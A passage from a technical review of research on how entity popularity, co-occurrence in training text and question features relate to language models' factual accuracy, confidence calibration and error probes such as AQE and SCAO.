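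Studies that sort entities by popularity beforehand avoid the circularity. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer texts that models wrote about entities. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular entities and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones, and the smaller models did worse on the rare ones.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of entity popularity depends on the model. It compared 200 entities in each of three popularity bands, using precision (the share of a model's statements that are right) and recall (the share of known facts included in those statements).

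| Model | Precision, least to most popular | Recall, least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.34, 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |

DeepSeek V3.2 followed the usual pattern. GPT-5.4 stated more of the known facts about popular entities, but a smaller share of its statements were correct. Perhaps it states fewer facts about obscure entities and mostly those it has learned well. For this model, a confidence score that rose with popularity would rise as the share of correct statements fell. Llama 4 Scout's recall hardly changed with popularity. This may be due to refusals as much as missing knowledge, since Li also found that the model answered far fewer questions than its size would predict and suspected that it had been heavily trained to refuse.

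### Why repetition and varied wording help

A language model learns facts as a by-product of predicting the next token. Training on a sentence about Dante's birth in Florence adjusts the model's weights to make "Florence" slightly more probable in that context. Training on other text changes many of the same weights, so the effect of a few mentions can fade. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose rare knowledge. Li lists some of the mechanisms it describes, including dilution of the training signal for rare facts and interference between stored representations.

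Varied wording plausibly helps for a different reason. Fifty copies of one sentence mainly teach a model to complete that sentence, but a question may word the fact quite differently. If fifty documents each word it differently, they still share the connection between Dante and Florence, and a model that learns this connection can answer a question it has never seen. Famous entities tend to get both repetition and variety. Kandpal and colleagues count fifty copies of a press release the same as fifty independent articles, so their counts can't show how much repetition and variety each contribute.

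A model may also have stored a fact too weakly to produce it instead of a wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at questions that two models had answered wrongly with high confidence, and ranked the right answer among all the tokens the model could have produced. On TriviaQA the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA it was 16 for a Qwen model and 42 for Mistral-7B, and in about a third of Mistral's errors the right answer was not in the top 100. The two question sets differ in more than popularity, but the result suggests that when models get common knowledge wrong, the right answer is often among their top candidates, while they have much less to retrieve on obscure facts. Similarly, Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning and found that the reasoning helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the most obscure.

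A model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. Estimates cited by Li put the capacity at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If inference can only narrow an institution's founding year to between 1500 and 2025, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, and more reasoning can't make up for not having stored it. A larger model can store more such facts, and it tends to store the more frequent ones first.

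### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a relation between a model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern and the share of those facts that appear once in training. Its main example is birthdays, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's.

The proof builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of future birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday never appears in the training set. The model can only guess at those, and with 365 possible dates it will nearly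 always be wrong.

Let sr be this share (the singleton rate), N the number of training examples, and E the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2/E term allows for lucky guesses and similar effects, and the next term allows for sampling error. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities for whole responses depart from those in the training text. This kind of calibration differs from the calibration of stated confidence, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 0.18. The theorem also guarantees that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 0.20, so the two bounds are close for large training sets. With only 10,000 examples, the sampling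 term exceeds 0.9 and the lower bound is useless.

The errors in the proof come from facts the model never saw, and it may remember every fact it saw once. A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it hadn't seen a person's birthday, but then it would no longer match its training text, in which people asked for a birthday often give one. The bound therefore applies to base models, before later training changes their behaviour. It also assumes that each fact can appear in only one form, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can appear in several.

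*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier bound that did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this bound becomes trivial once the corpus is large relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

The theorem is based on how often a fact is stated, not how often a person is mentioned, so fame predicts accuracy in this setting only because text about famous people is more likely to include the fact.

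### What the measures of popularity miss

Researchers therefore have to choose between measures that are easy to obtain and measures that come closer to the fact itself.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Readers' interest in the entity | How much training text covers the entity, and whether it states the fact |
| Sitelinks | How many language editions cover the entity | The length and content of that coverage, and everything outside Wikipedia |
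| Wikidata statements | How many facts contributors have recorded | How often other text repeats them |
| Documents naming the question's entity | Exposure to the entity | Whether those documents state the fact |
| Documents naming both the entity and the answer | Likely exposure to the fact | Whether the document connects the two in the right way |

Only the last measure requires the right answer, so it can't be computed from the question alone. The choice of corpus for the counts matters little. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between five corpora's document counts for the same trivia questions. Different models have therefore had broadly similar exposure to these facts, and an outsider's estimate of popularity for one model also works well for others.

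The evidence conflicts on whether an entity's fame affects accuracy after accounting for the model's exposure to the fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of mentions of the question's entity also predicted accuracy overall. But the correlation disappeared among questions with fewer than five documents naming both the entity and the answer. This suggests that fame does not help a model answer questions about facts it has hardly seen.

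Ni and colleagues measured how strongly each of three signals correlated with accuracy, controlling for the other two. For songs and their performers, the average correlation across six models was 0.31 for co-occurrence in Wikipedia documents and 0.16 for the song's sitelinks. For films, the averages were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25, although the paper describes co-occurrence as substantially stronger in both cases. A film's sitelinks may have remained predictive because they also reflect its exposure in training text outside Wikipedia, such as reviews and forums, which a count of Wikipedia documents misses.

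For basketball players' birthplaces, the popularity of the correct city was the best predictor of accuracy in two of the three models tested. A model that guesses large cities will be right more often about players born in them, even if it knows nothing about the players.

Ni and colleagues also compared questions with similar co-occurrence counts and found higher accuracy when co-occurrence was large relative to the entity's sitelinks. They take this to mean that models learn a fact more easily when it is one of the main things people write about an entity. But at equal co-occurrence, a higher ratio means a less famous entity, so the finding is hard to reconcile with their correlations for films and songs, which imply that fame helps. Co-occurrence may still have varied within each group of questions, which could explain the discrepancy.

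Even good measures of reputation can fail to predict whether a model recognises a particular person. Li reports that a leading model can give entirely different responses about two researchers with similar citation counts, and that it tends to recognise people whose work has had broad impact and miss those whose citations come from many incremental papers.

### Which features of the question matter

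Accuracy depends on the kind of fact a question asks for. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy was high for questions about an entity's country and did not rise with the entity's popularity, probably because models can often guess the country from a name. Questions about colours have few likely answers, so a model that always answers "red" will sometimes be right. Directors and authors are harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions was lower and, in larger models, more dependent on popularity. The exact wording had less effect, as changing the question template made little difference to the results.

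There is less evidence on other features. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) studied granularity, meaning how fine or broad the descriptions in a text are. Its score runs from 0 to 100, with lower values for finer descriptions. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, while "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. The study tested five models, one both with and without extended reasoning, on 16,689 questions from four sets. Accuracy was lower on sets with finer questions and answers. The averages for other question features were as follows.

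| Question set | Accuracy | Word frequency | Syntactic depth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 5.0% | 0.15 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| SimpleQA | 7.8% | 0.51 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| SQuAD | 30.2% | 0.66 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.5% | 0.81 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

Question length and syntactic depth (the number of levels in a sentence's grammatical structure) show no consistent relation to accuracy. The hardest set has the shortest and simplest questions, and the next hardest has the longest and most complex. Accuracy rises with word frequency, though Ellinger and colleagues call that relation mild and note that fine-grained terms also tend to be rarer words.

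Four question sets are too few to separate these explanations. Granularity and word frequency both put the sets in the same order as accuracy, but any unrelated feature would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same. The sets also differ in other ways. SQuAD is a reading comprehension test, but the models here saw only the questions, while TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

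Granularity also differed between the individual questions that models got right and those they got wrong. The questions had an average score of 70 when models got them right and 65 when they got them wrong. The correct answers to those questions averaged 59 and 46, respectively. These averages pool all four sets, so they may partly reflect the differences between sets. The difference was larger for the answers, but someone who reads only the question can at best guess how precise the answer has to be.

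There is good evidence that accuracy varies with the fame of the entity and the kind of fact asked about. Granularity and word frequency plausibly correlate with accuracy too, but this still needs testing within a single question set. The evidence that a question's length and syntax are general signs of difficulty is weak. They could still predict errors within one dataset if, for example, most of its long questions were about a subject on which the model does poorly.

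## How confidence varies with popularity when the answer is wrong

When a model's answer is right, popularity and knowledge usually go together. If it correctly names the director of a famous film with 95% confidence, that confidence could reflect the film's fame or the stored fact. If confidence still rises with popularity among wrong answers, successful recall can't be the reason, because the model failed to produce the fact in every case.

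A confidence score that rises with popularity on wrong answers isn't necessarily bad. In the worked example, the best score, which combines fame with the detector, averages 0.37 on wrong answers about famous entities and 0.09 on those about obscure ones. The detector score alone averages 0.18 on both.

### Confidence in the wrong director

Ni and colleagues ran the main study of confidence in wrong answers. Besides their film questions, they asked who performed a song (2,157 questions) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309 questions), all drawn from Wikidata. They tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all now several generations old. They measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer, and it was high even where accuracy was very low. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 4% of the basketball questions right,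 but its average confidence on them was 0.79.

The study measured three popularity signals for each answer: the number of sitelinks for the entity in the question, the number of sitelinks for the model's answer, and the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both. These signals overlap because famous directors share documents with more films, so a plain correlation between confidence and co-occurrence might only reflect the director's fame.

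Ni and colleagues used partial correlation to account for this overlap. To test co-occurrence, they ranked the answers by confidence and by each of the three signals. They then used linear regression to predict the confidence rank and the co-occurrence rank from the two fame ranks, and correlated the prediction errors. A positive correlation means that, among wrong answers with similarly famous films and similarly famous named directors, confidence tends to be higher when the film and director appear together more often.

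Ni and colleagues calculated partial correlations between confidence and co-occurrence among wrong answers. They left the Qwen2.5 models out of the basketball analysis because those models got so few answers right.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.267 | 0.458 | −0.102 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.179 | 0.140 | −0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.221 | – |
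| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.219 | 0.253 | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.229 | 0.237 | – |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. For ChatGPT on songs, co-occurrence accounts for 43% of the variation in confidence ranks that the fame signals leave unexplained, but for nine of the twelve film and song results, it accounts for only 2% to 7%.

ChatGPT's high values may partly come from the answer key. The study counted an answer as right only if it contained the listed name, so a model that named the other director of a jointly directed film would have been marked wrong. Such an answer would have high co-occurrence and probably high confidence. ChatGPT made only 828 errors in about 9,600 film answers. If the study had wrongly marked 2% of those answers as errors, they would make up almost a quarter of the 828. The same number of wrongly marked answers would have little effect on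 the results for a model with thousands of real errors.

With the other two signals held fixed, the popularity of the film or song was only weakly related to confidence in wrong answers, with partial correlations between −0.01 and 0.11. A confidence score given before answering could use this popularity cue because it comes from the question. Co-occurrence depends on which answer the model gives, so an outsider could look it up only after seeing the answer.

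A person's name can become a likely answer because it often appears alongside a film's title, even if the model hasn't learned how that person is connected to the film. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that language models are biased towards learning which words appear together, and that they store these statistics in different layers from factual associations. If many documents mention a film's producer alongside its title, the producer's name may become a likely answer to almost any question about the crew.

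Confidence also varied somewhat with the fame of the wrong answer. On films, the partial correlation between the two was between 0.19 and 0.31 for the five open models, but −0.11 for ChatGPT. Part of the positive correlations could come from averaging token probabilities, which can overstate confidence in a name, especially if a famous person's surname is easy to predict from the first name.

In the basketball results, by contrast, co-occurrence had no consistent relation to confidence, while the player's own fame had a partial correlation with it of about 0.16 in all three models. Ni and colleagues point out that few documents mention a player together with a birthplace. The median count for ChatGPT's wrong answers was one, so there was little variation in co-occurrence to correlate with confidence.

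Larger models did not have weaker correlations. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlations for films and songs were slightly higher at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. But this is a poor test of the effect of scale, since the 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one on both films and songs.

These counts are only proxies for what the models saw in training, and Ni and colleagues stress that their correlations don't show that popularity caused the overconfidence.

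### How popular the wrong answers are

In *Popular but Wrong*, the pattern the title describes is clearest in the questions about basketball players' birthplaces. When ChatGPT named the wrong city, that city had a median of 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the true birthplace. Its 8,667 wrong answers included only about 1,150 different places, which suggests it was guessing large cities.

On films, the wrong directors ChatGPT named were typically much more obscure than the true ones (a median of 5 sitelinks against 21) and shared fewer documents with the film (2 against 5). On songs, the wrong performers were somewhat more popular than the right ones (39 sitelinks against 31.5) but again shared fewer documents with the song.

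Ni and colleagues also report how often a wrong answer was more popular than the true one. For the five open models, this was the case for 48% to 64% of wrong answers on films, 44% to 60% on songs and 69% to 79% on basketball. Picking names at random from the same pool as the true answers would give about 50%, so most of the film and song results show little or no preference for popular names, but the basketball results do show one. Only about 5% to 10% of wrong answers on films and 9% to 16% on songs co-occurred with the question's entity more often than the true answer did.

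The film and song results therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the title. Models are more confident in wrong answers that are associated with the entity in the question, but they don't generally replace an obscure right answer with a famous wrong one.

### Recalibrating with popularity

Ni and colleagues next trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's confidence and the three popularity signals. Mean confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050, averaged over models and question sets.

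Most of that improvement doesn't require popularity. They trained the same network on confidence alone and also tried isotonic regression, which rescales confidence with a curve that never decreases.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token probability | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Network with confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
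| Network with confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE and by itself reduced mean confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. Co-occurrence helped the network separate right answers from wrong ones with similar token probabilities, so the Brier score and AUROC improved while ECE barely changed.

For these comparisons, Ni and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers wherever accuracy was below 25% or above 75%. Adding co-occurrence still raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876 with the original proportions, although ECE rose slightly, from 0.031 to 0.041. Co-occurrence also raised AUROC, from 0.830 to 0.861, when they trained the network on one model and tested it on another. The gain was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845, when they trained and tested it on different question sets.

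The success of this recalibration doesn't show that the original confidence measured knowledge. The network learns how often answers with a given confidence and co-occurrence turn out to be right, and any such average is calibrated whatever its inputs measure. The added information also came from Wikipedia, not from the model. It works as a crude fact check, since a film's real director usually appears in some document with the film and a wrongly named one often doesn't. Among the open models' film answers, the median co-occurrence was 11 to 24 for right answers and 0 or 1 for wrong ones. (When the models had to estimate the popularity signals themselves, the benefit was much smaller.)

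For films and songs, the model's original confidence, measured by token probability, added little to co-occurrence as a predictor of whether an answer was correct. Using only a threshold on the co-occurrence document count, Ni and colleagues correctly classified 87.6% of film answers and 87.3% of song answers as right or wrong. A network that also used the model's confidence reached 89.5% and 88.4%. Confidence helped more on basketball, where co-occurrence is a weak signal, raising the figure from 62.0% to 69.9%.

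That overlap has two possible explanations. The model's confidence may have followed mere association between names, or the model may have learned the right director from the documents the researchers counted. In the second case, confidence based on real knowledge would also rise with co-occurrence, so co-occurrence counts alone can't separate the two explanations.

The recalibration also suggests that models can be overconfident without relying too much on popularity. Ni and colleagues divided answers into quarters by confidence and found that in every quarter, right answers had higher co-occurrence on average than wrong ones. The original confidence was therefore too high overall, but co-occurrence had too little influence on it, just as entity popularity had too little influence on the scores that Chen and colleagues tested. A model that underuses popularity in this way can still be more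 confident in popular wrong answers than in obscure ones.

### Famous wrong options in multiple-choice tests

The failure looks larger in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, which tested 22 open models on 12,210 four-option questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. Accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular, while average confidence hardly changed.

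Much of that fall comes from how the researchers built the questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers selected three of them by Wikipedia page views. In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer. The researchers also rescaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option scores 1. The right answer therefore always scores below 1, and it reaches the top band (above 0.7) only if its page views come close to those of the most popular option. Even a model that picked letters at random would be wrong almost every time it chose an option from the top band.

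The paper's breakdown for the popular trap on MuSiQue, one of its four question sets, doesn't show a steady decline either. Accuracy was 0.46 in the low band, 0.57 in the middle and 0.035 in the high, while average confidence was 0.53, 0.57 and 0.52. The models were badly overconfident when they chose famous options, but nearly all of those choices were wrong by design, so the comparison can't show that fame caused the overconfidence.

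Even the version with randomly selected wrong options is not neutral, because the researchers kept a question only if at least three candidates were more popular than its right answer. This rule excluded questions with very famous right answers.

Comparing accuracy between versions is a fairer test of whether popular options attract models, because only the wrong options change. Averaged over the 22 models and four question sets, accuracy was 42.5% with randomly selected wrong options, 43.8% with famous ones and 43.3% with ones less popular than the right answer. Famous wrong options therefore did not make these models wrong more often. The paper suggests that some famous options had so little to do with the question that models could easily rule them out.

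Commercial models were less accurate when the wrong options were famous than when they were random. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. The way the popularity bands are defined can't produce these drops, so they are the paper's best evidence that popular options attract wrong choices. However, the researchers couldn't measure these models' confidence because they had only the letters the models chose.

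The paper offers two further findings as evidence of attraction to popular options. First, when models made errors on questions they could answer without options, they picked an option more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time. This is close to guaranteed in the popular trap, where every wrong option is more popular than the right answer. Second, 29% of errors in the popular trap became right answers when the wrong options were less popular. But average accuracy was almost the same in the two versions, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong.

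Confidence did not generally rise with the popularity of the chosen option. On EntityQuestions, the largest of the four sets, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.39 to 0.07 across models in the popular trap, where the right answer is always the least popular option. In the version designed to make the right answer the most popular, all 22 correlations were positive, between 0.04 and 0.17. The correlation would change sign in this way if confidence weakly tracked correctness. But these correlations include both right and wrong choices, so they can't show how confidence varied among errors alone.

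The paper also proposes a correction that lowers the probability of popular options. In the popular trap, the correction raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% and greatly improved calibration. But always choosing the least popular option would be right on essentially every question in that setting, so the gain is weak evidence of how the correction would do on ordinary tests. With less popular wrong options, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

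### Stated confidence and planted associations

Both studies relied mainly on probabilities from models without confidence training. Results for token probabilities may not apply to the confidence a model states in words. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked models to label their answers "certain" or "uncertain". Across four models and up to three question sets, the correlation between these labels and token-based confidence was only 0.13 to 0.38.

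In the same paper, two GPT-3.5 models answered 1,513 questions asking for a celebrity's parent and 1,513 asking for a child of that parent. The parent questions are easier because text about celebrities more often mentions their parents. The published percentages imply that ChatGPT called 68% of its wrong answers "certain" on the parent questions and 36% on the child questions. For the other model, the shares were 49% and 31%. Stated confidence in errors was also higher on the more familiar material, but the comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways. For example, a parent may have several children, while a question about someone's mother has one answer.

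Factors other than popularity also inflate stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. In some cases they gave close to 0% confidence to a user's wrong answer and up to 60% to their own. Popularity can't explain that difference, because it doesn't depend on who gave the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on PopQA and two other question sets.

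In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether associations in the training text can cause such problems. They controlled the text by training small language models on descriptions of invented people, linking surnames to attributes such as birth city and varying the probability, ρ, that a surname determined the attribute. As ρ rose, token-based measures and linear probes became much worse at detecting hallucinated answers. Models trained to say "I don't know" also refused fewer questions about people they had never seen, and larger models (up to a billion parameters) did no better.

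This is causal evidence that associations can hide a lack of knowledge, but the experiment varied the links between surnames and attributes, not fame. A strong link is also useful evidence about a person's attributes. If ρ is 0.9 and new people follow the same pattern, a guess based on the surname will be right at least 90% of the time, so high confidence in it would be well calibrated even though the model had never seen the fact.

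Wang, Dong and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They measured association as the share of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's entities and the model's answer, out of all articles that mention either. As this share rose, the models rated their own confidence higher on a scale of 1 to 5, and ten answers to the same question agreed more. They say that this held even for wrong answers, but they describe the averages as covering the models' responses in general, so higher accuracy could explain part of the rise.

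For the two open models, they also tested how well different scores detected errors at each level of association, much like the within-group AUROC test that the fame score failed in the worked example. In the group with the strongest associations, most scores did barely better than guessing. Linear probes also became less accurate as association rose, so the weakness isn't limited to untrained token probabilities.

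## Predicting a model's errors from the question text alone

A correctness probe can rely on cues in the question, because a model's activations also encode the question. To find out how much of the probe's score could come from these cues, researchers train a second predictor whose only input is the question text and compare the two on the same test questions.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

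Seo and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They first record which questions a model, such as Llama-3-8B, answers correctly, and save its hidden state (one layer's activations) at the point where the answer begins. They then train a probe, here a small neural network, on the hidden states.

One approach treats the hidden state s as a mixture of question-side information, s_Q, and model-side information, s_M. Because s_M cannot be extracted and tested separately, this approach estimates what s_Q contributes and subtracts it.

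To estimate s_Q they use sBERT, the 22.7-million-parameter encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. A second network of the same design learns to predict Llama's right and wrong answers from sBERT's numbers. This relies on two assumptions. One is that sBERT captures simple properties such as topic and format about as well as Llama does. The other is that the few facts sBERT holds have no relation to the facts Llama holds. The second network's score is the AQE, and

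model-side contribution ≈ probe's score − AQE.

The usual metric is AUROC. Seo and colleagues multiply it by 100, so guessing scores 50. On the six datasets they tested with Llama-3-8B, the question-only predictor scored between 67 and 83. They point out that earlier studies had reported scores above 80 on such datasets as evidence that probes detect hallucinations.

### Incomplete labels, topic and format

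Seo and colleagues describe three main shortcuts that let a question-only predictor succeed.

Incomplete answer labels make some kinds of question look harder than they are. ParaRel, for example, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A predictor trained on ParaRel's labels learns to predict an error whenever a question asks for a person's field of work, and completing the answer key would remove that advantage. Another dataset, Mintaka, adds conditions that leave only one answer, such as asking for the director of *The Goodfellas* who also attended a particular film school.

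Topic is a strong cue in ParaRel because Llama-3-8B answers nearly every question correctly in some of the dataset's 31 topics and almost none in others. A predictor that has learned that the model is weak in history will give a low score to a question about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model can answer most questions about Lincoln correctly.

Question format also affects accuracy. On Mintaka, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of questions with numerical answers. Guessing explains part of the high accuracy on yes/no questions.

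Seo and colleagues list further cues, such as questions whose answers change over time ("How old is Barack Obama?"), and expect that others remain undiscovered. They therefore estimate the total effect of shortcuts instead of removing them one at a time.

### What happens when the topics change

On ParaRel, when the training and test questions cover the same topics, the probe on Llama-3-8B has an AUROC of 88.76 and the question-only predictor has 82.61. Guessing has an AUROC of 50, so the question-only predictor achieves 84% of the probe's improvement over guessing without access to Llama.

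Seo and colleagues then trained both predictors on 15 topics and tested them on the other 16. The question-only predictor's score fell to 57.55 and the probe's fell to 70.34, which widened the gap between them to 12.79. The question-only predictor did worse because knowing that Llama does badly on fields of work helps little with topics absent from training. Much of the probe's original score must also have depended on the topics it was trained on.

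They ran similar comparisons on Mintaka and on Explain, a set they built to test long answers.

| Test questions (Llama-3-8B) | Probe | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, shared topics | 88.76 | 82.61 | 6.15 |
| ParaRel, separate topics | 70.34 | 57.55 | 12.79 |
| Mintaka, original | 77.09 | 66.67 | 10.42 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 75.70 | 64.06 | 11.64 |
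| Mintaka, same exclusions, separate topics | 72.79 | 61.62 | 11.17 |
| Explain, shared topics | 84.68 | 69.40 | 15.28 |
| Explain, separate topics | 68.55 | 61.89 | 6.66 |

The paper prints a difference of 8.54 for the original Mintaka set, but its scores give 10.42. Subtracting 68.55, the question-only accuracy listed for a different dataset, HaluEval, gives the printed value. With the corrected figure, removing the shortcuts hardly changes the difference on Mintaka, although Seo and colleagues say it is larger in the refined datasets.

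The conclusion can also depend on the performance measure. On HotpotQA without its yes/no and two-choice questions, the probe beat the question-only predictor by 17.80 points of AUROC but only 0.28 points of accuracy.

The results on Explain are the opposite of those on ParaRel. Every Explain question has the same wording except for the name, as in "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'". When Seo and colleagues trained on books, films, music and sports and tested on the remaining topics, such as history and politics, the difference fell from 15.28 to 6.66. The probe had probably learned patterns within the training topics that sBERT missed, such as which kinds of musician Llama describes accurately. If the difference had reflected a general awareness of what the model knows, it would be unlikely to shrink by more than half when the topics changed. Seo and colleagues conclude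 that probes on hidden states generalise poorly to long answers.

### Problems with the subtraction

The subtraction assumes that question-side and model-side information contribute additively to AUROC, but they don't. In the earlier worked example, fame alone had an AUROC of 80, the detector alone had 90, and the two together had 95. The subtraction gives the detector 95 − 80 = 15 points, although the detector alone scores 40 points above chance. If all the test questions were about obscure entities, fame would do no better than chance, and the subtraction would give the same detector 90 − 50 = 40 points.

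The rise on ParaRel from 6.15 to 12.79 could have the same cause. Seo and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that the probe uses more model-side information when the question-side cues are weaker, but it could also occur if the probe used the same amount of model-side information in both tests.

They describe the subtraction as a Shapley analysis, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. A full Shapley value averages what a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could join. The detector's Shapley value is the average of 40 (if it comes before fame) and 15 (if after), or 27.5. AQE counts only what model-side information adds after question-side information, so anything that both could predict is credited to the question.

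A weak encoder causes the opposite error. In most cases, sBERT probably can't tell a famous film director from an obscure one, though a well-read person could. Any information in the question that sBERT misses stays in the difference and counts as model-side, so AQE is closer to a lower bound on how much the question reveals. A full-size language model would be a stronger outside predictor because it recognises many more names.

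A better encoder closes the gap in at least one case. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which represents each question by 3,072 numbers, to predict the errors of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a classifier using these numbers slightly outperformed the probe on the models' own activations. Subtracting the classifier's score from the probe's would give a negative model-side contribution, which can't be a meaningful amount of self-knowledge. The probe was deliberately simple and scored each question only by its position along the line between the average activations for right and wrong answers. A more flexible probe might have outperformed the classifier.

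Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also applied the predictors trained on TriviaQA to other kinds of questions. The probe now beat the best of the other methods, which included the models' stated confidence, by 10 to 22 points of AUROC on the birth years of notable people. Its lead was 5 to 18 points on questions about which country a city is in and 4 to 15 points on questions about Olympic gold medals. No method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

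They conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that is missing from the question's meaning. The results are good evidence that probes don't use only topic and format, because a rule about trivia topics would barely help predict errors about birth years. But the model's familiarity with a person or city is also a shortcut, and a signal of familiarity should transfer just as well as a signal of competence.

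### Confidence from one-word answers

Seo and colleagues also looked for a score that contains less question-side information to begin with. They expected a token probability to carry much less of it than a hidden state, because a token probability is a single number, while a hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, which is plenty to encode the question's topic and format.

Ordinary token probabilities have a different problem. Models often begin an answer with words that require no knowledge. When Llama explains the novel *Breaking Dawn*, it tends to start by repeating the title, and it gives those words a high probability whether or not it knows the book. Seo and colleagues therefore add the instruction "You must answer in only one word." They call this method Semantic Compression by Answering in One word (SCAO). With the instruction, the most likely first token for *Breaking Dawn*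 was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the name of the series. They write that Llama began with part of the entity's name in 84.5% of ordinary answers on Explain and 12.1% of one-word answers, though their table reverses these figures.

The SCAO score is the average probability of the n most likely first tokens, with n chosen on the training questions. On ParaRel with separate topics, the one-word instruction raised the score's AUROC from 59.51 to 73.12, above the probe's 70.34. Combining SCAO with the hidden state raised the AUROC to 76.09. With shared topics, SCAO alone reached only 69.23, compared with 88.76 for the probe. On Explain, SCAO was weaker than the probe even with separate topics (62.28 compared with 68.55).

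SCAO's steadier performance suggests that it relies less on topic rules learned in training, but it doesn't show that the score is purely model-side. Seo and colleagues can't apply AQE to it, because AQE requires a predictor that starts from a full hidden state. A single number can still vary with the format of the question, and averaging makes this more likely. On Mintaka, the average correlated best with correctness at around n = 15. The score is then 1/15 whether one token has all the probability or fifteen share it equally. It therefore measures whether the model has narrowed its answer to a short list, and a question that asks for a colour or a month already limits the answer in this way.

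### Word-count baselines

Several papers from 2026 use simpler predictors outside the model. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. A linear classifier then learns which words are associated with wrong answers.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared this baseline on mathematics and coding problems with linear probes that read the model's activations before it had written anything. The paper also tested predicting success from question length alone. These are some of its AUROCs.

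| Model and task | Probe | Word counts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

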